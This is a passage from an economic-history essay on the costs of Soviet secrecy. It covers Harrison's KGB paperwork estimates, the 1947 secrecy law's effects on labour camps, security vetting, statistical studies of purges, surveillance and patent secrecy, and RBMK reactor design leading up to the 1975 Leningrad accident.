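The figures for 1954 to 1982 are the most useful. In those years, tracking secret papers produced more files than any other activity, and police work came next with 20 percent. Until 1953 the KGB and its predecessors were fighting an armed resistance in Lithuania, which accounts for three quarters of the files from that period. After 1982 the share for tracking secret papers is probably far too high, because 249 ledgers happen to survive from 1984 and 1985, while staff destroyed many other papers as Soviet rule collapsed.

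The true share for those years could be higher than 34 percent. Before 1984 the archive typically kept only two ledgers a year, but one office, the headquarters of the labour camps, filled 343 ledgers with incoming correspondence in two years. Harrison therefore suspects that officials burned most of the KGB's ledgers when they were no longer needed.

In 1973 about 1.3 million secret items went in and out of the KGB's Lithuanian offices, roughly 1,000 for each employee. Three senior officials asked their colleagues to stop producing unnecessary documents, but Harrison found no sign that anyone took specific steps to do so.

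It is much harder to say whether the rest of the Soviet state spent a third of its effort on tracking secrets. Harrison (2015), in *Costing secrecy*, ranks the assumptions needed to reach that conclusion. It is fairly safe to assume that the Lithuanian KGB worked like the KGB elsewhere, but less safe to assume that the KGB was no more secretive than other Soviet organisations, many of which had plenty of ordinary correspondence. He calls it "completely speculative" to assume that every activity used the same amount of paper per unit of effort. A clerk might take a minute to log a report that an officer had spent a week writing, in which case a third of the paper would represent much less than a third of the work.

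Harrison sometimes overstates his own figure. In a later review of his research, he writes that officials used nearly as much paper registering secret correspondence as writing the original secrets, but a share of 34 percent works out at about half as much. The estimate is also of little direct use for judging research, because physicists do much more than paperwork. A rocket institute could have had the same proportion of ledgers in its files as the KGB and still have spent most of its money and time building rockets.

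### The American comparison

For comparison, Harrison looked at what the American government spent on protecting its secrets in 2010. The departments of Defense, State and Justice spent about $5.7 billion on this, equal to 3.1 percent of the $184.6 billion that went mainly to military personnel, diplomacy and the courts. The Lithuanian share is about eleven times as high.

This comparison probably makes the Soviet burden look too large. The American figure is a share of money, while the Lithuanian one is a share of files. By 2010 American officials had computers for work that Soviet clerks did by hand. The American total also includes the pay of many soldiers who rarely handled a secret document, whereas the KGB was a police agency whose work depended on them. An FBI office in 1970 would make a fairer comparison. Harrison admits that his benchmark is not completely satisfactory and thinks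 that improving it would take a detailed study of a Western agency's Cold War files.

Secrecy can also do harm when little is spent on its record-keeping. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised American intelligence agencies for keeping information from one another. In Harrison's reading, part of the problem was that they had spent too little on managing information.

### The 1947 law and the labour camps

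In 1947 Stalin suddenly made secrecy much stricter, which let Harrison study how it changed people's behaviour. Stalin did this after Nina Klyueva and Grigory Roskin, a married couple working on an anti-cancer agent, shared early results with American specialists. Officials held hundreds of closed meetings to condemn the couple, but the police arrested neither of them. A law of June 1947 then punished careless disclosure with years in a labour camp. The approaching nuclear test, which Lezina emphasises, may have been a second reason for the law.

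In *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs*, Harrison (2012) studies how the secrecy law affected the labour camps. He treats the law as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. The camps had not caused the scandal over cancer research, so they are a reasonable test of how stricter secrecy affected an organisation trying to carry on as before.

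Like a business, a labour camp bought food and fuel, sold timber or metal, and had an account at the state bank. Its location was now a state secret, so a commandant who gave a supplier his address risked imprisonment. In February 1949 an official in Moldavia reported that the local oil distributor was returning the camps' fuel orders. The orders had to be classified as secret because they contained an address, but the distributor could accept secret orders only from military units.

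In January 1949 the interior ministry told camps to identify themselves in open correspondence only by a mailbox number. This soon disrupted payments as well, because the state bank held the camps' accounts under their full names and refused payments that did not match. The camps could no longer lawfully repeat those names, even though the bank already knew them.

Officials in Moscow drafted one solution after another. They considered calling the camps "troop units", until the ministry's accountants pointed out that troop units could not borrow from the state bank and that the camps would lose 10.6 billion roubles of credit. Another official said the new name would expose the camps, because everybody knew that the bank did not fund troop units. A later draft called them "facilities", but the ministry adopted neither name. Even a camp that wanted to replace its worn-out seals waited months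 for permission. The ministry issued new rules on 27 February 1953, four years after the complaint about fuel and six days before Stalin died.

The camps kept working because people found ways around the law. Commandants also wrote to their superiors about the problem. This gave them some protection, because anyone who knew about the illegal workarounds and let them continue shared the blame. Harrison thinks officials lost many thousands of working hours to this correspondence, but he has no count of the hours or estimate of how much less the camps produced.

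Some of the trouble came from the interior ministry's own orders, such as the one on mailbox numbers, and a more competent ministry might have had fewer problems under the same law. The atomic project seems to have managed better. In July 1949 the ministry's transport section reported that the camps building the secret nuclear plants already had a working system for shipping goods under mailbox numbers. A high-priority programme could apparently get arrangements that an ordinary timber camp had to wait for.

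### How much secrecy a ruler would choose

Harrison uses a simple model to explain why Stalin might have accepted these costs. Let σ be the level of secrecy and *X* the most the economy could produce. *L*(σ) is what the ruler loses when people trade goods or information without permission, and *C*(σ) is the cost of doing official business. The ruler is left with *X* − *L*(σ) − *C*(σ).

A little secrecy prevents a lot of unauthorised dealing, but each further increase prevents less and adds more to the cost of official business. The ruler does best where a small increase in secrecy reduces the losses from unauthorised dealing by exactly as much as it raises the cost of official business, or −*L*′(σ) = *C*′(σ). The net result changes very little close to that point, so a ruler could choose considerably more secrecy than is best without noticing much harm.

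The labour-camp papers provide evidence for only half of this model. They show that *C* rose when secrecy increased, but not how much unauthorised dealing the law prevented, since camp officials had little opportunity to share secrets with foreigners. Harrison therefore cannot say whether Stalin went too far by his own standards. Those standards also differed from a scientist's, since in 1947 Stalin counted it as a loss that two researchers had told other researchers about a possible treatment for cancer.

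### What the police held against people

By 1971 about a quarter of the 16,000 employees at Lithuania's ten or so most sensitive workplaces had clearance. Managers regularly wanted more clearances than the KGB would give. The KGB refused around 7 percent of requests in both 1973 and 1981. That rate probably understates how many people the system kept out, because managers had little reason to put forward anyone who would obviously fail.

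In December 1972 the KGB in the city of Panevėžys sent its superiors several lists of people with compromising material in their files. Some held senior posts, six had clearance for top-secret papers despite this material, and ten had failed to get clearance because of it. The table combines Harrison's averages with totals worked out from his data.

| | In senior posts | Cleared for top-secret papers | Refused clearance |
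|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79 | 6 | 10 |
| Items held against them | 128 | 10 | 28 |
| Items about their own present conduct | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Average age in 1944 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Average years of education | 12.5 | 13.3 | 14.2 |

Only 3 of the 128 items against the 79 senior staff concerned anything they were doing at the time, such as going to church or meeting foreigners without permission. Most of the rest concerned their families or what had happened to them during and just after the war. Some had been born into the pre-Soviet elite, and others had relatives whom the state had wanted to deport. Harrison concludes that the KGB could not tell what people really believed, so it relied on clues, such as family background, that were often misleading.

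However, present conduct made up a much larger share of the items against the people refused clearance, at 5 of 28. This suggests that the KGB gave more weight to recent behaviour when deciding than the longer list implies. All ten people refused were still in the posts for which they had needed clearance, so refusal was also less final than it sounds.

### Did vetting keep out the able?

If the KGB's errors had nothing to do with ability, they would have been unfair to the people concerned but might have done little harm to a laboratory with other good candidates. Vetting does more damage if it tends to keep out the more able people, an effect called adverse selection.

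The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) explain why a dictator might choose people in a way that has this effect. As Harrison summarises their model, a dictator most fears a subordinate who only pretends to be loyal and is clever enough to replace him. An incompetent traitor is less dangerous, so the dictator demands stronger proof of loyalty from able people than from mediocre ones. But a powerful dictator cannot easily get such proof, because everyone around him has learned to act loyal.

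Suppose the police have mild but mistaken suspicions about one loyal person in ten. A ruler who acts on these suspicions only when the candidate is brilliant will lose a tenth of his loyal brilliant people and none of his loyal dull ones. The Polish economist Włodzimierz Brus, who had lived under communism, believed that communism did produce a "negative selection" for servility and conformity.

The Panevėžys lists are the closest thing to a test, but they are too small to settle the question. The people refused clearance had on average 1.7 more years of education than the senior staff with material against them, as we would expect under adverse selection. But they were about five years younger, and younger people in Lithuania had generally had more schooling. When they are compared with the six people of similar age whom the KGB cleared, the difference falls to 0.9 years. Education is also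 only a rough guide to ability. A proper test would need the KGB's decision and a measure of ability for every applicant, and Harrison says this work has barely begun.

He gives two reasons why the losses may have been limited. The Soviet economy mostly needed ordinary people with basic training, and managers often kept people whom the KGB distrusted. The first reason is much weaker for secret research, where whether a weapon works can depend on a few exceptional people.

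The model also fits scientists less well than ministers, because a gifted physicist was less likely to overthrow a dictator. Beria spared Altshuler because the bomb project needed him, which is the opposite of screening able people harder. A local KGB officer vetting an ordinary engineer had a different reason to be strict. His superiors might blame him if the engineer leaked a secret, but nobody would blame him for an invention the engineer never got to make.

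### What secrecy did to research

Secrecy rules also gave designers and factory managers a way to avoid scrutiny. In the 1930s weapons designers used them to hide their projects from rival designers and potential military buyers. This weakened the competition between bureaus that normally helped the army choose good weapons. Factory managers refused to tell the defence ministry what its weapons cost to make, even though the law set the price at cost plus a fixed margin. The ministry complained repeatedly, but the industry delayed. Press reports suggest the same things were still happening fifty years later.

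According to Harrison's *Secrecy*, the Leningrad party chief, Andrei Zhdanov, complained to party secretaries from the city's secret arms factories in December 1936 that the people responsible for new production lines did not know what the programmes were. He said the enemy found out before party officials did. Zhdanov had strong reasons to support secrecy, which makes his complaint more convincing.

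Secrecy probably also led teams to repeat one another's work. If two institutes cannot know about each other's research, only someone above both can notice that they are working on the same problem. Harrison cites the biologist Zhores Medvedev for a link between technological secrecy and duplicated inventions but gives no count. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because the Soviet state sometimes deliberately set teams to work on the same problem and benefited from the competition.

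Fridkin's photocopier is a clearer loss. His colleagues had been using it to copy foreign articles that were not secret, and other institutes never got to use such a machine. Harrison finds that the state treated early digital technology similarly, keeping it from anyone it did not consider completely reliable. Nobody can say which discoveries were delayed as a result.

By the 1980s secrecy kept even the country's leaders from finding out what their weapons cost, so they could not sensibly decide whether the money would be better spent on something else. The official defence budget for 1980 was 17.1 billion roubles, while the CIA's estimate was 94 billion. When Gorbachev wanted to publish the true figure, officials could not work it out, because the state had hidden so much of the cost in subsidies to arms factories. In 1989 he announced 77.3 billion, which outside experts still thought was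 too low.

### Fomin's objection

In *The myth of Leviathan*, a long and hostile review of Harrison's later book, the Novosibirsk economist Fomin (2024) argues that the Soviet Union was so secretive mainly because of the threat of war. Fomin thinks Harrison is wrong to trace this secrecy to the Bolsheviks' habits as an underground party and their wish to stay in power.

Fomin has a reasonable argument from timing. If the habits of the underground had caused the secrecy, it should have been strictest just after the revolution, when the old conspirators were still in charge, but the government published a great deal of economic information in the 1920s. It began to publish less in the early 1930s, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and Soviet military spending had risen from 2.3 to 8.2 percent of national output in two years. In 1957, when it had nuclear weapons and long-range missiles to protect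 the country, it resumed publishing its statistical yearbook. Fomin also shows that Britain and Germany stopped publishing economic statistics during the Second World War.

The military threat was real, and Fomin is right that any government in that position would have hidden a lot. But the threat explains what the Soviet state published better than how it handled papers internally. The secret police had already written the basic rules for secret documents by 1927, in what Fomin calls the period of greatest openness. He is also wrong to suggest that newspaper coverage of the political trials shows the state did not hide the mass killings of the 1930s, because the police carried out most of the executions in secret.

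Fomin spends several pages on wartime Britain but does not discuss the Lithuanian files, the effects of the 1947 law on the camps or the clearance lists. Even if he were right about the motive for secrecy, those findings would not change much, because a clerk took just as long to fill in a ledger whether the purpose was to protect the country from invasion or the party from its citizens.

His argument bears more on how much of the cost was avoidable. If the Soviet Union faced a greater military threat than the United States did in 2010, some of the gap between 34 percent and 3.1 percent may reflect that threat rather than the Soviet system. A Western weapons programme during the war or the early Cold War would be a better comparison, because its officials also feared spies and kept records on paper.

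## Statistical studies of purges, dismissals and surveillance

Nobody appears to have published a statistical study of how Soviet scientists' output changed after the police arrested their colleagues. In a 2024 review of research on Russian economic history, the economists Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, Sergei Guriev and Andrei Markevich found no systematic evidence beyond case studies on how well Soviet research and development performed (quoted in Fadeev, Lerner and Moscona, *Constructing the Soviet Patent Dataset*, 2025). According to *Science under Threat* (2026), there is little evidence from any country on how political shocks change what scholars choose to study.

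Economists have measured the effects of purges, dismissals, informers and secrecy orders on groups other than Soviet secret scientists, including Red Army officers, German professors and American firms. Some of these groups resembled the staff of a Soviet weapons laboratory much more than others did.

### Comparison groups

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without an arrest by looking at a similar group that the police left alone. Suppose two institutes each published 40 papers a year until 1937. The police then arrest several scientists at one of them, and its output falls to 28. Output at the other falls to 35, because the whole country is preparing for war. The arrests reduced the first institute's output by 7 papers a year, the difference between its fall of 12 and the other's fall of 5. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if output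 at the two institutes would have changed by the same amount without the arrests.

That assumption is hard to believe for the Great Terror. If the police picked an institute because one of its projects had just failed, its output might have dropped anyway, and the method would overstate the harm from the arrests. The method can also understate it. Scientists at the second institute knew about the arrests at the first, and if fear led them to drop a risky project, the terror caused part of their own fall from 40 to 35. Such comparisons can measure how much more one group suffered than another, but not the harm both groups shared. They can't measure the effect of a secrecy rule that applied to every laboratory in the country, because there is no unaffected laboratory to compare.

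### What the Soviet records would allow

Researchers may soon be able to study whether Soviet inventors invented less after the police arrested their colleagues. Fadeev and his co-authors have collected more than 2.8 million Soviet and Russian patents and inventors' certificates, dating from 1924 to 2025. A certificate gave the inventor recognition and a payment, while the state owned the invention. The certificates name the inventors, but until the 1960s they did not record where an inventor worked, so identifying colleagues would take a lot of work. The team plans to use biographies to fill in some of the employers.

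Secret inventions are a bigger obstacle. By their count, 491,617 certificates are still classified in Russia, whereas the American patent office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. From 1959 the official bulletin of inventions printed the numbers of secret certificates without their descriptions. It listed certificates by technical class, so the neighbouring entries often reveal a secret invention's field. Certificate 124377, for instance, is listed between two inventions for separating solid materials and probably concerns something similar. But the bulletin did not list the top-secret weapons inventions that the defence ministry handled, and the entries without descriptions begin 21 years after the Great Terror ended.

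Even a complete count of certificates would be an imperfect measure of invention. Martens (2021) explains that Soviet and East German planners used patents to measure innovation and set targets for it. An institute under such a target could file more certificates without inventing anything more useful.

The uneven pattern of arrests might help researchers compare institutes. In *Transmitting Terror*, Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026) link stronger radio reception to more repression, and find that areas with a strong signal had substantially more sentences that the state later reversed. If radio reception was unrelated to the quality of local research, an economist could compare institutes in places with strong and weak signals. However, so many of the important institutes were in Moscow, Leningrad and Kharkov that there are few places to compare.

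Research on the secret laboratories themselves still relies on other kinds of evidence. Orlova's *Sekretnaia laboratornaia zhizn' v SSSR* (2019), a study of secrecy in Soviet nuclear laboratories from 1940 to 1970, uses published documents, memoirs and long interviews. Such sources can show how people worked around a rule, but not how much more they would have discovered without it.

### Industry after 1937

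Soviet industrial output grew by 10 to 12 percent a year from 1928 to 1937, then by only 2 to 3 percent a year until 1940. Many economists blamed the approaching war, which led the government to move resources into weapons. Others, including Alec Nove and Naum Jasny, thought the purges had thrown management into chaos. Katz (1975) tested the two explanations against each other in *Purges and Production*, using a production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to its capital and labour.

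She mainly used a type of production function that allows for machines and workers being imperfect substitutes. In its standard form,

*Y* = *A*[*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. The number *a* sets the weight of capital, *r* reflects how easily machines can replace workers, and *A* measures efficiency. If industry slowed because it was getting fewer new machines and workers, *K* and *L* would account for the slowdown. If the purges had disrupted management, the same machines and workers would have produced less, and *A* would have fallen.

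The purges probably did disrupt management. In November 1938 only 24 percent of people in important railway posts had held them for at least a year. About 97 percent of directors in heavy industry were party members, and Katz estimates that 246,000 people were purged from the party in 1937 and 1938. Even a Soviet history from the 1960s partly blamed "groundless mass repressions" for shortages of iron ore and coke.

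But switching a tractor factory to tanks also lowers efficiency for a while, so a fall in *A* would not rule out the war. The only comparison group is the same economy in earlier years, and there are only three annual figures after 1937. It would take very unusual data to separate two causes that arrived almost together. The slowdown is also a poor guide to secret research, because it covers all of Soviet industry, and weapons designers had higher priority for scarce resources than most factories.

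### The Red Army's senior officers

Better data exist for the army. Zakharov and Sonin (2024), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, compiled biographies of the 1,863 officers who held general-grade ranks in 1936. In two years the secret police arrested almost two thirds of them, and the state executed almost half. Sonin had also helped develop the model in which a dictator fears able subordinates more than mediocre ones, and the biographies let him and Zakharov check it against the actual arrests.

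Two economists compared Soviet officers of different ages who had the same rank and party history, and found that the younger ones were much more likely to be victims of Stalin's purge. An officer who becomes a general at 38 has risen faster than one who gets there at 50, so the economists treated youth at a given rank as a sign of competence and concluded that Stalin deliberately targeted the ablest officers. They also found higher risks for certain ethnic minorities, for higher ranks and for officers who had had contacts abroad.

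Zakharov and Sonin also find that in 1941 the army was more likely to promote younger officers, other things being equal. If the army thought younger commanders were better, the purge had removed the kind of officer it most needed. The two researchers call this the first systematic evidence that the Great Terror directly affected the Red Army's disastrous performance at the start of the war.

"Directly" is too strong, because the results show that the purge fell on officers with a trait that the army later rewarded, not that particular units fought worse because they had lost their commanders. Rising young is also an ambiguous sign of ability. An officer could do so because he had a powerful patron, and the police would have arrested him when they destroyed the patron's circle, whatever his talent. The army may also have promoted young men in 1941 partly because the purge had left it short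 of older ones.

There is little reason to assume that the police chose scientists in the same way. A rocket designer had no troops to lead against Stalin, and the arrests at the rocket institute seem to have spread through forced confessions. If the police had chosen scientists that way, the loss to research would have been greater than one would estimate from the number of arrests.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

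Fabian Waldinger's studies of German universities are the closest equivalent to the missing Soviet study because they follow the scientists who stayed. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents. Some departments lost famous researchers and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how productive the remaining staff were, so the unaffected departments are a useful comparison group.

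*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) summarizes Waldinger's work as showing that doctoral students suffered when they lost eminent supervisors, but that established scientists did not become less productive after their co-authors left. Waldinger published his research on colleagues as *Peer effects in science*.

For the second result, Waldinger measured only the output of the scientists who stayed, which excludes the work Germany lost with those it dismissed. The result therefore doesn't show that a government can purge its laboratories without losing research. A department that lost half its professors could have produced half as much research while every remaining professor published as often as before.

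The finding about colleagues may also depend on how scientists work. Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors found that when star scientists died, the people who had written papers with them became much less productive. One possible reason for the difference is that modern laboratory scientists depend on one another more than German professors did in the 1930s. Weapons engineers depended on one another too. Soviet inventions listed about 1.6 more inventors each than American inventions of the same year and broad field, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (standard error 0.18). If anything, the arrest of one member probably did more harm to a Soviet design team than a dismissal did to a German mathematics department.

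Waldinger's result for students is easier to apply to the Soviet Union. Soviet genetics lost a generation of training between 1948 and 1964, and the German evidence is a reason to expect lasting damage from such a gap. But German students could still write to foreign colleagues and publish openly, and most professors who kept their posts did not face the kind of danger that Soviet scientists faced in 1938, so the German dismissals are much weaker evidence about the effects of fear than about the effects of losing colleagues.

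Alessandro Iaria and his colleagues studied the effects of scientific isolation during the First World War, when international cooperation collapsed. *Science under Threat* reports that the output of researchers cut off from leading foreign work fell during the war and stayed lower afterwards. Soviet controls on foreign journals and letters could have had a similar effect, though they lasted for decades, and spies supplied some of the missing information in a few favoured fields.

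### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on a large network of informers, and some counties had many more of them than others. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already discontented or had important factories. Those places might have done badly after 1990 for reasons other than surveillance.

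*The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of East German district borders. These counties probably had similar farms, towns and traditions, but they answered to different Stasi district offices, and one office might have recruited far more informers than the other. If people's trust in one another drops sharply at the border where the number of informers rises, surveillance is a likely cause. The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the border, which is not certain, because the district authorities had other responsibilities besides security.

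After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less. For economic effects, the 2015 version used a second method that controlled for each county's permanent characteristics. It found lower self-employment, higher unemployment, greater population losses and fewer patents per person in the 1990s and 2000s where surveillance had been heavier.

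The border comparison therefore provides weaker evidence about patents than it appears to. Controlling for a county's permanent characteristics does not account for later changes, such as the collapse in 1991 of a factory that the Stasi had watched closely. Migration could also explain the result. If inventors were among the people who left the more heavily watched counties, patents per person would have fallen there even if the inventors filed just as many in Munich. The summary of a later version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), no longer lists patents among the effects. That version combines the border comparison with a further statistical check that uses the Stasi's administrative structure, and reports lower trust, income and self-employment and higher unemployment. The study appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*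 in 2021.

These effects were measured across whole counties after the Stasi had gone. But the finding about trust is relevant to secret laboratories, where an engineer who found a fault had to decide whether to tell a colleague, and everyone knew that some colleagues were informers. Unlike the average East German county, these laboratories also had state funding and a job to finish, so the effect on their work could have been larger or smaller.

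### American patents under secrecy orders

The most detailed evidence on secrecy and invention comes from the United States. From July 1940 the American patent office could order an inventor to keep an application secret. The inventor got no patent while the order lasted, had no right of appeal and, from 1941, risked two years in prison for disclosure. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, in fields from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all of those still in force. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found 6,353 of these inventions among patents the office later granted. He left out the Manhattan Project, America's atomic bomb programme, because its patents stayed secret.

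At first sight secrecy seems to have done these inventions good. Later patents cited them more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. The reason is that officials picked out important inventions to keep secret. Gross needed to compare secret inventions with one another, and the sudden end of the programme gave him a way to do it. An application from 1940 could be secret for five years, while one from early 1945 was secret for only a few months. His estimate of the effect of shorter secrecy is

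(*S*₁₉₄₅ − *O*₁₉₄₅) − (*S*₁₉₄₀ − *O*₁₉₄₀)

where *S* is the share of secret patents that later patents cited and *O* is the same share for open patents in the same field. Subtracting the open patents removes changes that affected everyone, such as the end of the war.

Among firms and inventors without a government research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, and Gross describes those estimates as fairly precise zeros. The main threat to the result is that officials may have become more selective during the war, which would make the secret inventions of 1945 better than those of 1940. He finds no sign of this in the officials' correspondence or in the features of the patents that usually predict citations.

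The damage to later invention seems to have been temporary. Patents filed three or four years afterwards were less likely to build on an invention that had been secret for a long time, but the difference then faded. But firms with a high share of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government contracts. These firms may have given up the research or just kept their inventions out of the patent system. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large firms, which could have relied on trade secrets more easily, reacted less.

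He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy also kept technology out of public view, as officials wanted. New technical words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the secrecy orders were ending. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no comparable jump in books. This evidence is better than any available for the Soviet Union, though it does not show whether spies obtained the technology anyway.

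Only part of this applies to Soviet laboratories. American firms lost the chance to sell an invention and stop competitors from copying it, so they had a reason to leave the field. Soviet inventors never had that right, and a weapons institute could not choose to switch to civilian products. The loss of information is more relevant, because engineers in either country could not build on inventions they had never heard of.

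Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on how often later patents cited the inventions of government contractors, the organisations doing wartime research for the state. This may be the most useful result for judging a secret programme. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with other trusted people, especially military suppliers. The estimate does not prove that secrecy did them no harm, but it fits the idea that a government can keep research from outsiders without doing much harm to its own programme, as long as it lets insiders talk to each other. Soviet rules made it harder for insiders to do so. They also kept many inventions secret for decades, while the American government had lifted all but about 800 of its wartime secrecy orders by the end of 1945, and most of those remaining covered nuclear patents.

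### Prosperity near the camps

Some statistical findings might seem to suggest that repression had benefits. *Enemies of the People*, by the economists Toews and Vézina, uses archival records from 1952 to calculate the share of prisoners at each of 79 Russian labour camps who were "enemies of the people", the regime's name for political prisoners. This group included many engineers, managers and professors. The paper then compares the areas within 30 kilometres of the camps more than half a century later.

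In the average camp, 19 percent of prisoners were political. Compared with places near such a camp, places near one where the share was 47 percent now have 58 percent more night-time light per person, a common measure of prosperity. Firms there make 65 percent more profit per employee and pay 22 percent higher wages. Many prisoners stayed in the area after their release, and a 2016 survey shows that the grandchildren of political prisoners are more likely than other people to have gone to college. Toews and Vézina conclude that prisoners passed their education on to their families, who made the local economy more productive.

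The police may have distributed political prisoners almost at random. Neither a camp's industry nor the local climate, soil or resources predicts how many it received, and the Soviet state did not later invest more in places that received more of them. But differences in education look too small to explain such large effects on their own. In 1939 only 1.8 percent of camp prisoners had a higher education, against 0.6 percent of the population. Even if all these graduates were political prisoners, they made up no more than about 6 percent of the political prisoners, so a camp where the share of political prisoners was 28 percentage points higher would have had a share of graduates less than 2 points higher. The prisoners of 1952 may have been different, and schooling below college level could matter too. With only 79 camps, a few unusual towns could also strongly affect the estimate.

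Whatever the exact size of the effect, the study compares camp towns with other camp towns, not with a Soviet Union in which the same people had stayed at home. The camp towns benefited from education that the prisoners had received before their arrest. An engineer who settled in Magadan and raised educated children there would probably have done the same in Leningrad, and Leningrad's loss does not appear in the figures. The figures also omit the hundreds of thousands of people whom the state executed during the Great Terror and who never reached a camp. The economist Nikolai Kondratiev did research in prison at Suzdal for several years before the state executed him in 1938.

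### Soviet mathematicians abroad

Soviet mathematics was strong despite decades of censorship and isolation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran used records of mathematical papers from the previous 70 years to measure the effect on American mathematicians. They compared those working on subjects in which Soviet researchers specialised with those whose subjects overlapped little with Soviet work.

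After 1992, the first group published less and were less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The emigrants' papers roughly made up for the shortfall, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. Jobs and journal pages were limited, and the emigrants were good enough to take a large share of them.

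Borjas and Doran measured the emigrants' effect on Americans. They did not estimate what the same Soviet mathematicians would have achieved with open borders, so their results do not show that isolation had made them better. The emigrants were also not a random sample, because American universities presumably hired the best people they could get. Part of their advantage came from knowing results and methods that few Americans had seen. Separating two groups of researchers makes each group's knowledge look valuable when contact resumes, but both could have been using that knowledge for years.

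Isolation had not always been so strict. In 1936 a political campaign targeted the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, accusing him, among other things, of saving his best results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but Borjas and Doran say the affair cemented the separation from the West. They also quote Polyak, who worked in Soviet mathematics during the Cold War. He remembers the 1940s and early 1950s as the worst time, and 1955 to 1970 as both the least oppressive period and the golden age. His account suggests that repression was not the source of the field's strength, since its best years came when repression was lightest.

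Mathematicians also needed little equipment, so they could do excellent work without the suppliers, test stands and large teams that rocket engineers depended on. But nobody could publish a paper without a permit confirming that it broke no security rules, and Polyak recalls that working at a classified institute made everything drastically more complicated.

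## Accidents in secret Soviet programmes

Accident records are the most direct evidence of how secrecy affected safety work. Most of the major accidents in Soviet secret programmes happened after Stalin's death, when the state no longer shot engineers for failed tests, so the records also help to separate the effects of secrecy from those of terror.

Secrecy can make accidents more likely by stopping a warning at one plant from reaching another. It can leave staff afraid to report a fault or ask for a delay, because they have nobody to turn to outside their chain of command. It can also exclude any independent body that might inspect and reject a design. These effects could all contribute to a single accident, alongside causes unrelated to secrecy, such as haste, cost and bad design.

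The accident with the fullest record is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Chernobyl was a civilian plant, but the ministry responsible for its reactor design also made the country's nuclear weapons, under the deliberately dull name of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building.

### How the reactor worked

Chernobyl's reactors were a type called the RBMK. In any reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which gives off heat and more neutrons, and these split more nuclei. Power stays level when each split leads on average to exactly one more. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Water flowed up through separate tubes, past the fuel, where it carried away the heat and partly boiled.

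The water also absorbed some of the neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. If the power rose and more water boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium, so the power could rise further. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where the voids are steam bubbles. In most Western reactors the chain reaction depends on water to slow the neutrons, so it weakens when the water boils away.

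Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from a steady state, and it is positive when power is rising. Physicists often compare it with β, the small share of neutrons that appear seconds after a nucleus splits instead of at once. Below one β, the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons to grow, so power rises slowly enough to control. Above one β, it can grow without them, and power can multiply within a second.

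The RBMK's designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise to about 2β and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations, the first of them in 1980, gave about 5β and no shutdown. These figures come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's second review of the disaster, usually known as INSAG-7. Much of the detail about who knew what comes from a 1991 report, reprinted there, by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. Shteynberg had been an engineer at Chernobyl, so he had some reason to be hard on the designers, but he documented his case from their own letters and reports.

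Operators controlled the power with rods that absorbed neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. This graphite kept water out of the channel when the operator raised the rod. The graphite was shorter than the seven-metre core, so a fully raised rod had 1.25 metres of water beneath its graphite. When the rod started to fall, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up for a few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

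This hardly mattered if plenty of rods were already partly in the core, because their absorbers started to slow the reaction at once. Engineers expressed the amount of absorber still in the core as a number of rods, called the operating reactivity margin. Calculations after the accident showed how much the emergency shutdown depended on it:

| Margin when the operator pressed the emergency button | Effect |
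|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Reduction of less than one β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

### The accident at Leningrad

The first RBMK started up in 1973, about 70 kilometres from the centre of Leningrad. The weapons ministry ran this plant, while the Ministry of Power would run the RBMKs at Kursk and Chernobyl.

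Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the events at the plant on the night of 30 November 1975. The shift had cut the reactor to half power to take one of the two turbines out of service for repair. An engineer then disconnected the wrong generator, the one still working at full load, and the reactor shut down automatically.

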